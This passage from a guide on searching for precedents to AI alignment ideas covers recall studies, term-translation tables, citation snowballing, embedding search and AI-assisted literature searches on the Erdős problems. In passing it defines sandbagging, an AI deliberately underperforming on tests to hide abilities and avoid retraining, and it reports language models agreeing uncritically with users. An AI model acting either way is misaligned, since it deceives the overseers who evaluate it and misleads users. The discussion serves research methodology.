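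Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. They drew random samples from the parts of the collection likely to contain more of them, and had the lawyers judge the samples without telling them where the documents came from. Across the 40 requests they measured, recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. True recall may have been lower, since they may have missed relevant documents in the parts they didn't sample.

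Most of the failures occurred because the searches and the documents used different words. The paralegals searched for "accident" together with relevant names. People who were angry about the event called it an accident, but those who might be blamed called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting began, "We all know why we're here." For another request, the team started with three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

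One device had at least five names. The lawyers knew it as "trap correction", but it appeared in other documents as "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and engineers who tested it in another city called it the "air truck". Blair and Maron searched for more than 40 hours to find these names, and stopped because they ran out of time.

Some relevant documents contained no general term. A search for "steel quantity" missed reports that gave only counts of girders, beams and frames. Anyone looking for precedents will often meet this problem. For example, an article about mechanics who recommend needless repairs may fully describe a misdirected incentive without using the word "incentive".

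The lawyers were wrong about their recall because they could see only what they had found. On average, 79% of the documents a search retrieved were relevant, so the searches looked successful. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996), a retrospective on the study, calls this mistake the "fallacy of abundance", a term from the information scientist Don Swanson. Finding a lot on a subject creates the illusion that little remains to be found. An alignment researcher who reads fifty papers on reward hacking, all by other AI researchers, could easily make the same mistake.

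### Salton's objections and Blair's reply

Gerard Salton, who had spent decades developing automatic text retrieval, disputed Blair and Maron's interpretation of their results. In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986), he accepted the 20% figure but called it typical of working systems when users search narrowly. Narrow queries return few documents, most of them useful, while broad queries return more of the useful ones but also many irrelevant ones. Many researchers prefer narrow queries, but lawyers preparing a defence need broad ones.

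He also objected that Blair and Maron had no basis for preferring manual indexing because they had not tested it. In a trial on 44,000 aerospace documents, searches of titles and abstracts had an average recall of 78%, compared with 56% for searches of index terms assigned by experts. And he denied that broad searches of large collections must overwhelm the user. Medlars, a medical search service with over 700,000 documents, averaged 58% recall, and half of the documents it returned were relevant. Broader queries could raise recall to 89%, but users would have to read 500 to 600 documents per question, of which only about a fifth were relevant.

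Blair and Maron answered him point by point in a 1990 paper. In his retrospective, Blair argues that 20% was closer to a best case than a typical one. The lawyers and paralegals had spent a year choosing the documents for the system, so they were searching a collection they had already read. An engineer had also spent 18 months building a thesaurus for it, which cost about $150,000, but searches using the thesaurus found no relevant documents that ordinary searches had missed. It linked engineering terms to one another, whereas the lawyers needed the different ways people had written about the legal issues.

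Blair also warns that measured recall depends on how hard the evaluators look for missed documents, because a lazy evaluator finds few and so reports high recall. This is a reason to be careful with any high figure, including those Salton cites, but it doesn't show that the evaluators of Medlars or the aerospace collection were lazy. Those tests also used different documents and questions from the BART case, so they can't show how well a broader search would have done there.

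For someone checking a no-precedent claim, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both accept that a narrow query can miss most of the relevant documents. Salton's evidence suggests that a searcher can find many more of them by searching broadly and reading hundreds of results. But the Medlars searchers worked within medicine, where professional indexers had already grouped different names for a disease under one heading. Nobody has done that across economics, law, philosophy and computer science.

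### What a 1985 test shows about current search engines

Ordinary language caused the failures, so they will recur wherever a database returns only documents that contain the searcher's words. Many library and legal databases still offer this kind of search. Faster computers do not help, and larger collections make the problem worse, because a common word returns more documents than anyone can read and the searcher has to narrow the query.

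The 20% figure, however, is not an estimate of a modern search engine's recall. Current engines handle word endings and misspellings, rank their results, and often add synonyms. Some match by meaning, an approach that three of the four vocabulary researchers helped to start. In *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990) used patterns of which terms appear in which documents to look beyond a query's exact words. The documents differ too. Scholars write abstracts to help readers find their work, while some of the engineers in the BART case had reason to be vague. But those engineers had all worked on one project, whereas a search for precedents covers authors from many fields and decades. These differences have opposing effects, so it is hard to say whether a modern search across disciplines would do better or worse.

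Later evidence at least shows that the problem persisted after STAIRS. In 1996, Bates ran four differently worded queries about free speech on the internet through the search engine AltaVista. One paired "freedom of speech" with "Internet", and another paired "First Amendment" with "Web". No address appeared in the first ten results for more than one query. This does not measure recall, since a page missing from the first ten may have been eleventh, but few people read far down a list. Greenhalgh and Peacock's 2005 audit of a large review found that planned database and hand searches had supplied only about 30% of its sources.

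Searchers can also test their methods on cases where the answer is known. Economists' work on multitasking is a precedent, or close to one, for reward hacking. A researcher could describe reward hacking to a colleague who has never heard of multitasking, ask them to search in the usual way, and see whether Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 paper turns up. Ten or twenty such trials would give a rough estimate of the method's recall on that kind of question. The estimate would probably be too high, because the known cases are those somebody has already found.

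### Building a translation table

Keyword searching works better when the searcher collects other disciplines' terms for an idea before writing queries. A translation table is a convenient way to do this. It has one row for each element of the idea, taken from the element chart, and one column for each discipline. Each cell lists the words people in that discipline use for that element.

"Sandbagging" makes a good example. An AI system sandbags when it deliberately performs worse on a test than it could, perhaps to hide an ability that would lead its developers to retrain it. The idea has roughly four elements, and a first version of the table might look like this:

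| Element | Economics | Sociology of work | Clinical psychology | Accounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An overseer judges ability from performance | hidden information, adverse selection | time study, work measurement | cognitive testing | participative budgeting |
| The judgement affects later treatment | ratchet effect, ratchet principle | rate cutting | secondary gain, external incentive | target setting |
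| The agent performs below its ability | withholding effort | restriction of output, goldbricking | poor effort, suboptimal performance | budgetary slack |
| It does so on purpose, to affect that treatment | concealing productivity | systematic soldiering | malingering, feigning, faking bad | padding, low-balling |

A searcher can take the first terms from the indexes and chapter headings of textbooks and handbooks, including old editions, because disciplines also change their vocabulary over time. Subject thesauri, the lists of standard terms that librarians and database publishers maintain, supply more. Bates describes how experienced searchers would scan several thesauri in a subject area and enter every relevant term, even if the database didn't officially use it. Thesauri are not enough by themselves, as the lawyers' expensive one showed, so the searcher also needs words from articles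 and case studies about the problem.

The next step is to search each discipline's own databases with the terms from its column, joining alternatives within a cell with "or". Joining the rows with "and", so that every result mentions all four elements, loses relevant documents quickly. In an example from Blair and Maron, a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of a word and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it, so the search finds the document 42% of the time. For a second word, the chances are 50% and 60%, which gives 30%. If the chances are independent, a query that requires both words finds the document only 12.6% of the time. With five required words and every chance at 70%, the figure is below 3%.

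It is better to search for one distinctive row at a time and check the other elements by reading. In the sandbagging table, the last two rows are distinctive, since "adverse selection" alone would return much of modern economics. If a single row still returns too much, the searcher can require a term from a second row and then look at what this excluded. Blair suggests doing this systematically. The searcher keeps every term in the query but puts "not" in front of one of them, then in front of another, so that each new query returns only documents that the earlier ones left out. Deleting a term instead would also bring back the documents already seen.

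Each round of reading supplies search terms for the next. Bauman describes a common technique of looking for words that are frequent in the useful documents but rare in the whole database. For sandbagging, a textbook chapter on incentives might lead to the "ratchet effect". Soviet planners tended to raise a factory's target after a good year, so managers had a reason to hold output down. Economists who write about this also discuss factories that cut the rate per piece when workers produced more, which leads to sociologists' studies of "restriction of output". Those studies lead to "soldiering", the engineer Frederick Taylor's word in 1911 for workers deliberately keeping employers ignorant of how fast they could work. Taylor's workers seem to fit all four rows, but a search for "sandbagging" would probably not have found them.

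The psychology column comes from a separate literature, which nobody would find by adding synonyms for "soldiering" to a search. Clinicians have long had to detect people who fake memory loss, for example to win compensation. One method is a test with two possible answers to each question. Someone who remembers nothing will get about half right by guessing, so a score far below half suggests the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. People who test AI systems could use the same reasoning.

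The alignment term also needs checking, because "sandbagging" is an old word with several meanings. Golfers use it for a player who pretends to be worse than they are to get a better handicap, which is close to the alignment sense. Takeover lawyers use it for a buyer who knows that one of the seller's assurances is false, completes the purchase anyway and then sues. The legal literature on this is large, so a searcher should note the false match in the table so that nobody has to rule it out again.

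If a discipline seems to have no word for an element, the searcher should note this in the cell and name the textbooks and thesauri consulted. The searcher can reasonably stop when a full round of reading adds no new terms to any column. Often the time or money will run out first, as it did for Blair and Maron in the air truck search. The search log, which lists the databases, queries and dates, should also state why the search stopped, because a search that was still turning up new terms when it ended probably missed something.

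## Following citations between fields that do not cite each other

Citation search, also called snowballing, means finding papers by following reference lists backwards and later citations forwards. It can find papers that keyword search misses, because a citation links two papers whatever words they use. For example, when Samireh Jalali and Claes Wohlin reviewed research on software teams spread over several countries, their database search missed a paper on "cross-continent" development. They found it by snowballing, because people who work on the same problem tend to cite each other even when their terms differ.

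### The procedure

*Guidelines for Snowballing in Systematic Literature Studies* (Wohlin, 2014) describes a systematic version of the method. The list below follows that version but adds the indirect links, which Wohlin leaves out.

1. Choose seed papers to start from. They should all be clearly relevant, and they should come from different authors, years and publishers.
2. Read each seed's reference list for older papers that look relevant, and read enough of each one to accept or reject it.
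3. Use a citation database such as Google Scholar to list the later papers that cite each seed, and judge them in the same way.
4. Look for indirect links. Two papers that share many references often concern the same subject, as do two papers that later authors cite together (co-citation).
5. Use the newly accepted papers as seeds and repeat. Stop when a full round adds nothing.

*Guidance on terminology, application, and reporting of citation searching* (Hirt, Nordhausen and colleagues, 2024), known as the TARCiS statement, covers both kinds of indirect link. It came out of four rounds of questionnaires to 27 specialists in search methods, who wanted more research on how useful indirect links are. Indirect links can return far more papers than direct links do.

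Co-citation is especially useful for finding precedents because one author who has read both fields can create the link. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's 2018 paper on incomplete contracts cites both alignment papers and a 1991 article by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom. A searcher who starts from one of those alignment papers can follow citations forwards to the 2018 paper, then backwards through its references to the 1991 article.

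Combining backward and forward citation searches can make a large difference. In *Successful Combination of Database Search and Snowballing for Identification of Primary Studies*, Wohlin, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) started from nine seed papers, followed citations backward and forward from every accepted paper, and ended with 43 relevant articles. Running the two searches separately would have left them with 23.

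In his own test in 2014, Wohlin looked for studies of whether a company can use other companies' data to predict how much effort a software project will take. Starting from three seed papers, he judged 25 candidates in the first round and accepted seven. He accepted one of 223 candidates in the second round and none of 33 in the third, so he stopped. His eleven papers closely matched what two earlier teams had found through databases, though he had read their review and remembered roughly how many papers to expect.

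A strict reader would have rejected five of the eleven papers by their titles. Wohlin spotted four of those five from the passages where other papers cited them. Anyone looking for precedents should read such passages too, because the title of an economics article will rarely suggest a connection to a problem in AI.

### How much citation search finds

Writers on snowballing often quote figures from a review of how new ways of organising services spread through health care. The review cited 495 sources from 13 research traditions. Greenhalgh and Peacock (2005), in *Effectiveness and efficiency of search methods in systematic reviews of complex evidence*, traced how the review team found each source. The counts below come from their table, which the management scholar David Denyer reproduces in a guide to reviewing.

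| Method | Sources found | Time per useful source |
|---|---|---|
| Planned search of 15 databases | 126 | 40 minutes |
| Planned hand search of 32 journals | 24 | 9 hours |
| Reading reference lists | 218 | Not measured |
| Following later citations | 34 | 15 minutes |
| What the team already knew or had | 85 | Little |
| Asking colleagues | 29 | Little |
| Chance | 5 | None |

The planned search supplied 150 sources (30%), snowballing 252 (51%), and personal knowledge, contacts and chance together 119 (24%). The shares add up to 105%, presumably because the team credited some sources to more than one method. One of the chance finds was a major review that somebody handed to a team member in a coffee queue.

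A single review cannot show how well citation search works in general. The percentages are shares of what the team found, and nobody knows how many relevant sources it missed, so they do not measure recall. The comparison between methods was also uneven, because some of the reference lists the team read came from papers that the planned search had found. Results also depend on the subject. Greenhalgh and Peacock point out that four standard databases cover most good trials of medical treatments, and that searching 26 more had added only 2.4%. When Hirt and colleagues reviewed studies of citation searching itself, they found 52% of their material through databases, 28% through reference lists and 12% through later citations. A search for precedents probably resembles the health services review more than a search for drug trials, because it also has to cover many research traditions.

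Software engineers have made more direct comparisons. In *On the Performance of Hybrid Search Strategies for Systematic Literature Reviews*, Mourão, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) examined three reviews whose teams had searched databases and then snowballed. The database searches alone would have found 43% to 80% of the papers the teams eventually selected. One round of snowballing raised this to 90% to 100%. These figures leave out any papers that both methods missed.

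Mourão and colleagues also found that Scopus, a large index of academic papers, contained 50 to 95% of the selected papers, but the teams' queries retrieved only 14 to 35% of them. Most of the papers that the Scopus searches missed were therefore in the index, probably described in words that the queries did not include. Searching more databases with the same words would not have solved this.

Wohlin and colleagues found their 43 articles by repeating another team's review of how universities and software companies work together. The first team had run 54 search strings and listed 33 publications, only 20 of which were among the 43. The difference was partly a matter of judgement, because Wohlin and colleagues accepted papers in which collaboration was a side topic and the first team did not. When they counted only papers mainly about collaboration, they still had 36 to the first team's 19.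 They also decided which papers counted, and they acknowledge a vested interest in the method.

Some searches find much less. *Backsourcing of Software Development* (2021), a review of companies that bring outsourced programming back in-house, started with 33 seeds and accepted four of the 1,202 candidates that remained after duplicates were removed. That is a low yield for a literature review, but one full match is enough to refute a no-precedent claim.

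The TARCiS panel recommends that reviewers seriously consider citation search when a topic is hard to search for by keyword, for instance because its concepts are unclear or its terms vary. Both problems are common when an idea has only recently been named. The panel also advises against relying on citation search alone when the aim is to find everything, because researchers who repeated published reviews using only citation search usually missed papers that the original reviews had included.

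### When two literatures have no links

In Wohlin's 2014 test, a searcher could have started from any one of the eleven papers and reached the other ten. But the search would never have reached a second group of papers with no citations to or from the first. It would still have ended with a round that added nothing, just as a complete search does. Wohlin suggests charting which papers cite which, since many gaps can mean that papers are missing, but he warns that the chart doesn't help with an independent cluster.

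Few papers are completely isolated. A law article and an AI paper may both cite the same statistics textbook, so a searcher who followed every citation link might eventually cross from one field to the other. But if each paper cites 30 others, four steps backwards could lead to 810,000 papers. Small and Garfield, of the company that published the Science Citation Index, suggested using computers to find such indirect paths, but they accepted that this would also produce many more possible connections. Somebody would still have to judge which ones mattered.

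Don Swanson, the information scientist who described the "fallacy of abundance", looked for gaps of this kind in medicine. He used "undiscovered public knowledge" to mean conclusions that follow from published work but that nobody has drawn, because the relevant findings are in separate literatures. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two literatures noninteractive if neither cites the other and authors have seldom or never cited them together.

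Swanson's first example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up. Some researchers had reported that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others had reported abnormally viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's. In 1986 Swanson put the two findings together and proposed that fish oil might help these patients, which nobody had suggested in print. He compared 25 articles on fish oil with 34 on the blood changes that might relieve Raynaud's, and found no sign of the connection in their citations.

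*Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) reported that doctors had since tested the idea on 32 patients and concluded that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure". The full trial report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), describes a double-blind comparison with olive oil. The trial was small, but it supports Swanson's view that the two literatures were logically related.

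In the fish oil case, each literature contained half of the hypothesis. A full match requires a single work that contains all of it, so in 1986 Swanson could have correctly claimed that the hypothesis had no precedent. The case shows that researchers can study the same mechanism from two sides without citing each other.

Swanson's second example does include a precedent. In 1988 he described eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine, mostly from unrelated literatures. A few earlier authors had made the connection directly, and Swanson (2011), in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries*, returned to them. One of them, H. Vosgerau, reported in a German journal in 1973 that magnesium injections had quickly ended migraine attacks in ten patients. Only two articles cited the report over the next 15 years.

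Someone following citations through the migraine literature would almost certainly have missed Vosgerau's article on migraine and magnesium. But as late as 1987, a search of Medline, a medical database, for titles containing both "migraine" and "magnesium" returned only that article. An earlier claim would have been hard to find by either method, because it took up six sentences of a 1967 book on the pharmacology of magnesium.

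Swanson's 1988 paper cited Vosgerau and two other neglected articles. Those three had two citations in total before then and gained about 57 over the next ten years, nearly all from articles that also cited Swanson. One paper had joined the two literatures, so a citation search that finds nothing can succeed a few years later. This is a good reason to date every search.

### Why alignment is a hard case

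Many alignment ideas first appeared as posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and citation databases generally do not index forum posts. Hirt and colleagues warn that references to websites and other informal publications may be missing from these databases, so a searcher can find them only by reading reference lists. If an economist cited a post and remarked that its idea was forty years old, a searcher who looked up the post in a citation database would not find the remark.

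The usual Google Scholar settings can also hide forum posts. Wohlin and colleagues, for example, switched off "citations", which are works listed only because they appear in other papers' reference lists. Forum posts, if they appear in Google Scholar at all, will often be listed this way, so people searching for alignment work should leave the option on. They can also search the web for a post's exact title.

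Backward searching is no easier, because forum posts tend to have few references, as Yudkowsky's Sequences did, and many of their links lead to other posts. A searcher could read a hundred documents over several rounds without leaving the community that coined the term.

A precedent is older than the alignment term for an idea, so a citation search that starts from the term can reach the precedent only through the reference list of an alignment researcher who knew the older work, or of someone from the older field who has written about alignment. People who sincerely believe that an idea is new do not know of the older work, so their reference lists are a poor place to look for it.

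### Starting a search inside each discipline

Because these fields do not cite each other, the searcher needs separate seeds in every discipline that might contain a precedent. Wohlin recommends covering different communities in the seed set for the same reason. The searcher picks a recent survey and a few influential older works from each discipline's keyword results. One good keyword match is enough to begin, since citations can then lead to papers that use other words.

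A search for precedents for sandbagging, for instance, would need at least two sets of seed papers. Seed papers in economics may lead to the sociology of work, but the searcher would have to start again in clinical psychology, where authors have little reason to cite either field.

Varying the seed papers within one field is not enough to ensure that a citation search reaches another. Felizardo, Souza and colleagues, in *Assessing diversity in creating seed set for snowballing search*, repeated two software engineering reviews with seeds chosen to vary in author, year and place of publication. They report that relative recall, measured against all papers accepted in either the original or the repeat, rose from 0.921 to 0.97. However, ten alignment papers by different authors in different journals would satisfy the same criteria, and a search starting from them might still never reach economics.

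Influential seeds can have too many later citations to read. Huntington's 1957 book on civilian control of the military, an obvious seed for corrigibility, has thousands of citations. Google Scholar can search within the works that cite a given book, so the searcher could search them for "dismissal" or "removal from command".

After grouping the papers by discipline, the searcher can check whether any paper in one group cites a paper in another, or whether any later paper cites both groups. A paper that cites both may already compare them, so it is worth reading first. If there are no such citations, the searcher should treat the literatures as separate, and finding no precedent in one is no evidence about whether the other contains one.

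The TARCiS panel asks researchers to report their seeds, the directions they followed, the dates, the databases and the number of rounds. If they were still finding relevant papers in the last round, they should also explain why they stopped. A search log for a no-precedent claim should record this separately for each discipline. Readers can then see, for example, that the search used six seeds from economics and none from military history.

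Keyword and citation searches miss different things, so it makes sense to use both:

| Where the precedent is | Keyword search | Citation search |
|---|---|---|
| In the same field as the seeds, in unfamiliar words | Misses it unless the searcher guesses the words | Usually finds it |
| In a field with no links to the seeds, in familiar words | Finds it if the database covers that field | Misses it |
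| In an article that almost nobody has cited | Finds it if the title or abstract uses the expected words | Usually misses it |
| In a few sentences of a book on something else | Misses it unless the full text is searchable | Finds it only if somebody has cited the passage |
| In a forum post | Misses it in academic databases, may find it on the web | Usually misses it |
| In a field with no links to the seeds, in unfamiliar words | Misses it | Misses it |

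The case in the last row is probably common when an alignment idea has a precedent in another discipline, because scholars who never read each other have no opportunity to agree on shared terms. The two methods therefore tend to fail on the same papers, so finding nothing with both is weaker evidence that no precedent exists than finding nothing in two independent searches.

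## Searching by meaning and asking specialists

Keyword and citation searches both miss a precedent that uses unfamiliar words and belongs to a field with no citation links to alignment. Software that compares texts by meaning can find it, and specialists in that field may recognise the idea from a description.

### How software searches by meaning

Embedding search takes the method that Wulff and Mata used on personality scales and applies it to a whole library. A program computes an embedding, or vector, for each document and for the query, then returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. A query about "teaching to the test" might find an article that only mentions "coaching for examinations".

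Which papers the program places close together depends on how its developers trained it. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* that most embedding programs for scientific papers learn from citations. SPECTER, for example, learned to place a paper near those it cites and away from those it doesn't. If legal scholars and AI researchers don't cite each other, such a program will tend to separate their papers on the same problem, so it shares the main weakness of citation search.

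Researchers in different fields often use the same method under different names. For example, control engineers use the term "Kalman filter" for updating an estimate as new measurements arrive, while geoscientists use "data assimilation". Kulikowski (2026), in *Same Problem, Different Field*, measured the effect of these naming differences on 109 papers that use 18 families of methods. Working from abstracts, four programs trained on scientific papers did worse at matching papers across fields than a simple method based on shared words.

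Kulikowski then had a language model describe what each paper computes, without naming its field or any standard method. This raised average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the right papers rank near the top, from 0.222 to 0.513. The test used only methods already known to recur across fields, so it doesn't show how often an arbitrary idea has a match. The model also rewrote every paper in the collection, whereas someone searching an ordinary library can rewrite only their own description.

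A language-model search agent can make up for some of this. It rewrites the query in the terms of several fields, runs the searches, reads the results, and uses promising papers to choose its next queries. The agents in *ScholarQuest* (2026), a test of paper search, can search by meaning, look up titles and follow citations in both directions. An agent can also read a candidate paper with the question in mind, whereas an embedding program computes each document's vector before the question is asked.

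The mathematician Nikita Zhivotovskiy gives an example in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). To solve a statistics problem, he and his colleagues had proved a theorem about covering a geometric set with few points. He gave GPT-5 the unpublished statement and asked for similar results in other fields. It answered that their "ratio cover" was essentially the "approximate Pareto set" from multi-objective optimisation, which studies trade-offs between several goals. It also named a paper from 2000.

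The paper's proof contains a result of the same form, though the paper looked so unrelated at first that a reader could have taken the reference for an error. The older result covers more kinds of sets, but the number of points it needs grows with the range of values. The new theorem avoids this growth for convex sets. On the earlier grading scale this would be a partial match. Neither a search for "ratio cover" nor a search of the statistics literature would have found it.

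### Recall in recent benchmarks

Researchers usually test search tools by hiding a paper's reference list and counting how much of it a tool recovers. By that measure, the tools still miss a lot. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the papers that seven research agents retrieved with those that experts had cited in surveys. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.92% of the cited papers. In a later test of three newer agents, the highest recall was 25.14%. The newer agents gained recall mainly by listing more papers.

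These figures make the tools look somewhat worse than they are. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) notes that authors also cite papers for reasons unrelated to the topic, such as crediting software, and no topical search should find those. On 250 papers, its research agent had roughly ten times the recall of a plain keyword search. But the agent works by expanding each paper's existing bibliography, so it doesn't help when that bibliography contains nothing from the relevant field.

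*INSPIRE* (2026) comes closer to a search for precedents. The agent receives a research problem with the solution removed and has to find earlier work that the solution drew on. Agents found a single relevant paper more readily than a broad set of them. This makes them more useful for refuting a no-precedent claim, which takes only one full match, than for supporting one, which requires a search that missed nothing.

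Most benchmarks stay within a narrow range of fields. The main exception, by Jung and colleagues, has 1,300 queries from 26 fields. They looked for papers that had borrowed an idea from a paper on a different topic, and used a language model to discard the 91% of citations that did not involve such a transfer. They then used another model call to describe each borrowing paper's problem without the borrowed idea. In about 80% of cases, the idea came from a different field.

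Each search tool had to find the source of the idea among 151 candidates. The other 150 looked relevant but did not help. The table shows how often each tool included the source in its first ten results.

| Method | Source in first ten |
|---|---|
| Random order | 7% |
| SPECTER2, an embedding program for scientific papers | 9% |
| BM25, a standard keyword method | 16% |
| The two best existing embedding programs | 26% |
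| The best embedding program after training on similar cases | 70% |
| A language model that compared the candidates | 81% |

The gap between 26% and 81% is strong evidence that a language model should judge candidates from other fields, but recall in a real search is likely to be lower than 81%. The model had only 151 papers to consider, and the right one was always among them. In a library of millions, a method that takes less compute has to choose what the model reads, and the model can't find papers that this method leaves out. The test also puts embeddings at a disadvantage, because the team drew many of the wrong candidates from the top results of similar programs. Every connection in the test was one that an author had already noticed and cited, and connections that nobody has noticed may be harder to find.

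### What "open" meant on the Erdős problems site

The Erdős problems are a better test, because language models searched the real literature for answers that specialists had missed. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, launched Erdős Problems, a website that collects them and marks each as open or solved.

On Bloom's website, a disclaimer next to each open problem says that its status reflects "the current belief of the owner of this website" and that he may not know of some literature. In October 2025, when people began to describe solutions that GPT-5 had found in the literature as breakthroughs, Bloom repeated that "open" meant only that he personally knew of no paper with a solution. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who ran the main GPT-5 search, write in *Early science acceleration experiments with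 GPT-5* that the label roughly indicates that at least one professional mathematician had looked online for a solution and failed to find it.

Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 every open problem, as a link or a screenshot, and told it to search for a solution even though the problem was labelled open. It found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more. The site listed 685 open problems at the end of that October, so the ten solutions cover about 1.5% of the list. The true share with published solutions was higher. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google research agent, run in December on the 700 problems then marked open, produced meaningful answers to 13. Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. The agent identified five of those solutions itself, and people found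 the other three after the agent had solved the problems independently. Most of the eight problems had probably been on the list in October, when GPT-5 missed their solutions.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote in January 2026 that for most of the problems AI had solved, someone later found a solution in the literature. He kept a public record of AI work on the problems until 30 June 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 77 problems in that record with an AI-assisted literature search. Among the problems that AI addressed with little human help, it counts 24 for which someone later found comparable literature and 57 for which nobody had. These are not success rates, because the categories overlap and include partial and incorrect results. But the 24 cases show how often a result can look new until someone finds the older paper.

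### How differently the older papers were worded

Sawhney and Sellke describe several of the finds in detail, and searching with a list of synonyms would not have turned up most of these. Problem 515 is to find, for a function *f*, a path to infinity along which the integral of |*f*|^−λ stays finite for every positive λ. A 1984 paper studies integrals of *e*^−*F*, where *F* is in a broad class called subharmonic functions. Setting *F* = λ log |*f*| gives the integral in Problem 515, so the paper settles the problem, though it mentions neither Erdős nor his question. The searchers also had to check that the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows for the points where *f* is zero and the logarithm is infinite.

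In another case, GPT-5 had to supply a step of reasoning. A partial version of problem 750 asks for a set of nearly half the points in a network, with no two linked. A 1982 paper shows how to divide almost all the network's points into two groups with no links inside either group. The larger group solves the partial version, but the paper doesn't include this conclusion.

The solution to problem 1043 was a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper. Even the paper's reviewer for MathSciNet, the standard index of mathematics, overlooked it. Most of the work behind the comment was in a 1959 article in German, which GPT-5 translated.

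Sometimes the older work predates the question. Feng and colleagues note that an example Marshall Hall published in 1947 disproves problem 707, which Erdős posed decades later. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025), which discusses the case, ends with the question of which other Erdős problems had been solved before he posed them.

### What this means for lists of ideas without precedent

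A list of alignment ideas "without precedent", like Bloom's list of open problems, shows only what its compilers know of. Readers will take it for more than that unless each entry states who searched, where and when. Bloom's list contained many errors even though it had advantages that an alignment list lacks. Its problems have exact statements, nearly all the relevant literature belongs to one discipline, and hundreds of mathematicians can correct an entry in the comments.

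A claim of novelty can be wrong even when it is honestly hedged. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto announced that GPT-5.2 had solved problem 333, which "to the best of our knowledge" no human had resolved. Within hours, another user of the site pointed to a solution that Erdős had published in 1977. Barreto said this was the second time he had made such a mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

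Soon after GPT-5's finds in autumn 2025, Bloom, Tao and others began to post unsuccessful searches on the problem pages. Sawhney and Sellke call such a post a "soft certificate" that the solution is unlikely to be in print. Alignment researchers could also post their unsuccessful searches for precedents to an idea. This would help because people seldom disclose their failures, as Tao (2026) points out about AI work on open problems. But GPT-5 missed some published solutions in October, so an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that none exists.

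The comparison applies less to ideas that many people have discussed for years. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until his website made them popular. A widely discussed idea is less likely to have a precedent that everyone missed, but for alignment ideas, the discussion has to include people from the relevant fields. Even a thousand forum comments on corrigibility by AI researchers are unlikely to reach a scholar of agency law.

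### Typical errors and how to check for them

Language models invent references less often than they used to, but they still do it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers reports that GPT-5 seldom invents references and even the invented ones can point to something useful. It once gave him a nonexistent paper by an author who had written on closely related topics. When he complained, it gave him a real, highly relevant paper but named the wrong authors. To catch such errors, the searcher opens every work, finds the passage, and records the page number in the search log. If a work doesn't exist, the supposed author's other publications are still worth looking through.

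Language models also tend to agree with the user. When Gowers offered sketchy ideas for a proof, the models would reply that the ideas worked and fill in details that did not survive scrutiny. Someone who asks "Isn't this just the principal-agent problem?" may get the same uncritical agreement. A safer approach is to describe the idea in a fresh session without suggesting a match and see whether the model proposes the same one. The searcher can then ask which elements of the idea the candidate work lacks, and ask the same question about a work that certainly does not match. If the model finds a match there too, its agreement is not evidence that the candidate matches.

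The bias can also run the other way. Barreto and his collaborator Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer. They were asking for proofs, not literature searches, but a searcher who writes "I believe this idea is new, please check" may get a similarly weak search. Sawhney and Sellke's instruction to look for a solution despite the "open" label is a better template.

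A third error is to mistake surface similarity for identity. *IRPAPERS* (2026) summarises an earlier test called CiteME, in which an agent had to find the one paper that an excerpt referred to. Of the agent's errors, 32% came from stopping at a paper that matched only approximately. In a search for precedents, the element chart guards against this. The searcher asks for a quotation for each element, checks it in the original, and leaves the cell empty if there is none. This check usually rules out a jingle, where two fields share a word but not the idea. Because agents discard candidates too, the searcher should also ask for a list of the works an agent rejected, and read a few.

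Gaps in a search tool's coverage of books and older work are the hardest weakness to detect, because a missing book leaves no trace in the results. For example, an AI model solved Problem 281 with an elegant argument in January 2026, and a user of the site then noticed that a theorem by Rogers reduces the problem to a result that Davenport and Erdős published in 1936. Rogers's theorem does not seem to be available online, which may be why AI tools missed it. Even Erdős seems to have been unaware of the theorem when he posed the problem. A searcher can test a tool's coverage by paraphrasing a passage from an old book in the relevant field and checking whether the tool finds it. If it doesn't, somebody has to search library catalogues, scanned books and the indexes of printed handbooks.

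An idea that comes out of a conversation with a language model may already be published, even if the model cites no source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a question on error-correcting codes that had interested them for years, and it produced an elegant proof without giving a source. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. When they described the question to GPT-5 Pro in a new session and asked what was known, it named Alon's paper. Anyone who develops an idea with a model should run the same check before calling the idea new.

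### What specialists add

Feng and colleagues give the clearest account of how outside experts helped judge novelty. The longest and hardest part of their project was checking whether the solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended questions. At one point they counted nine apparently new solutions, but the number fell to five as they searched further and privately sent the results to outside experts. They do not report how many solutions the searches and the experts each ruled out, and they call the remaining five an upper bound.

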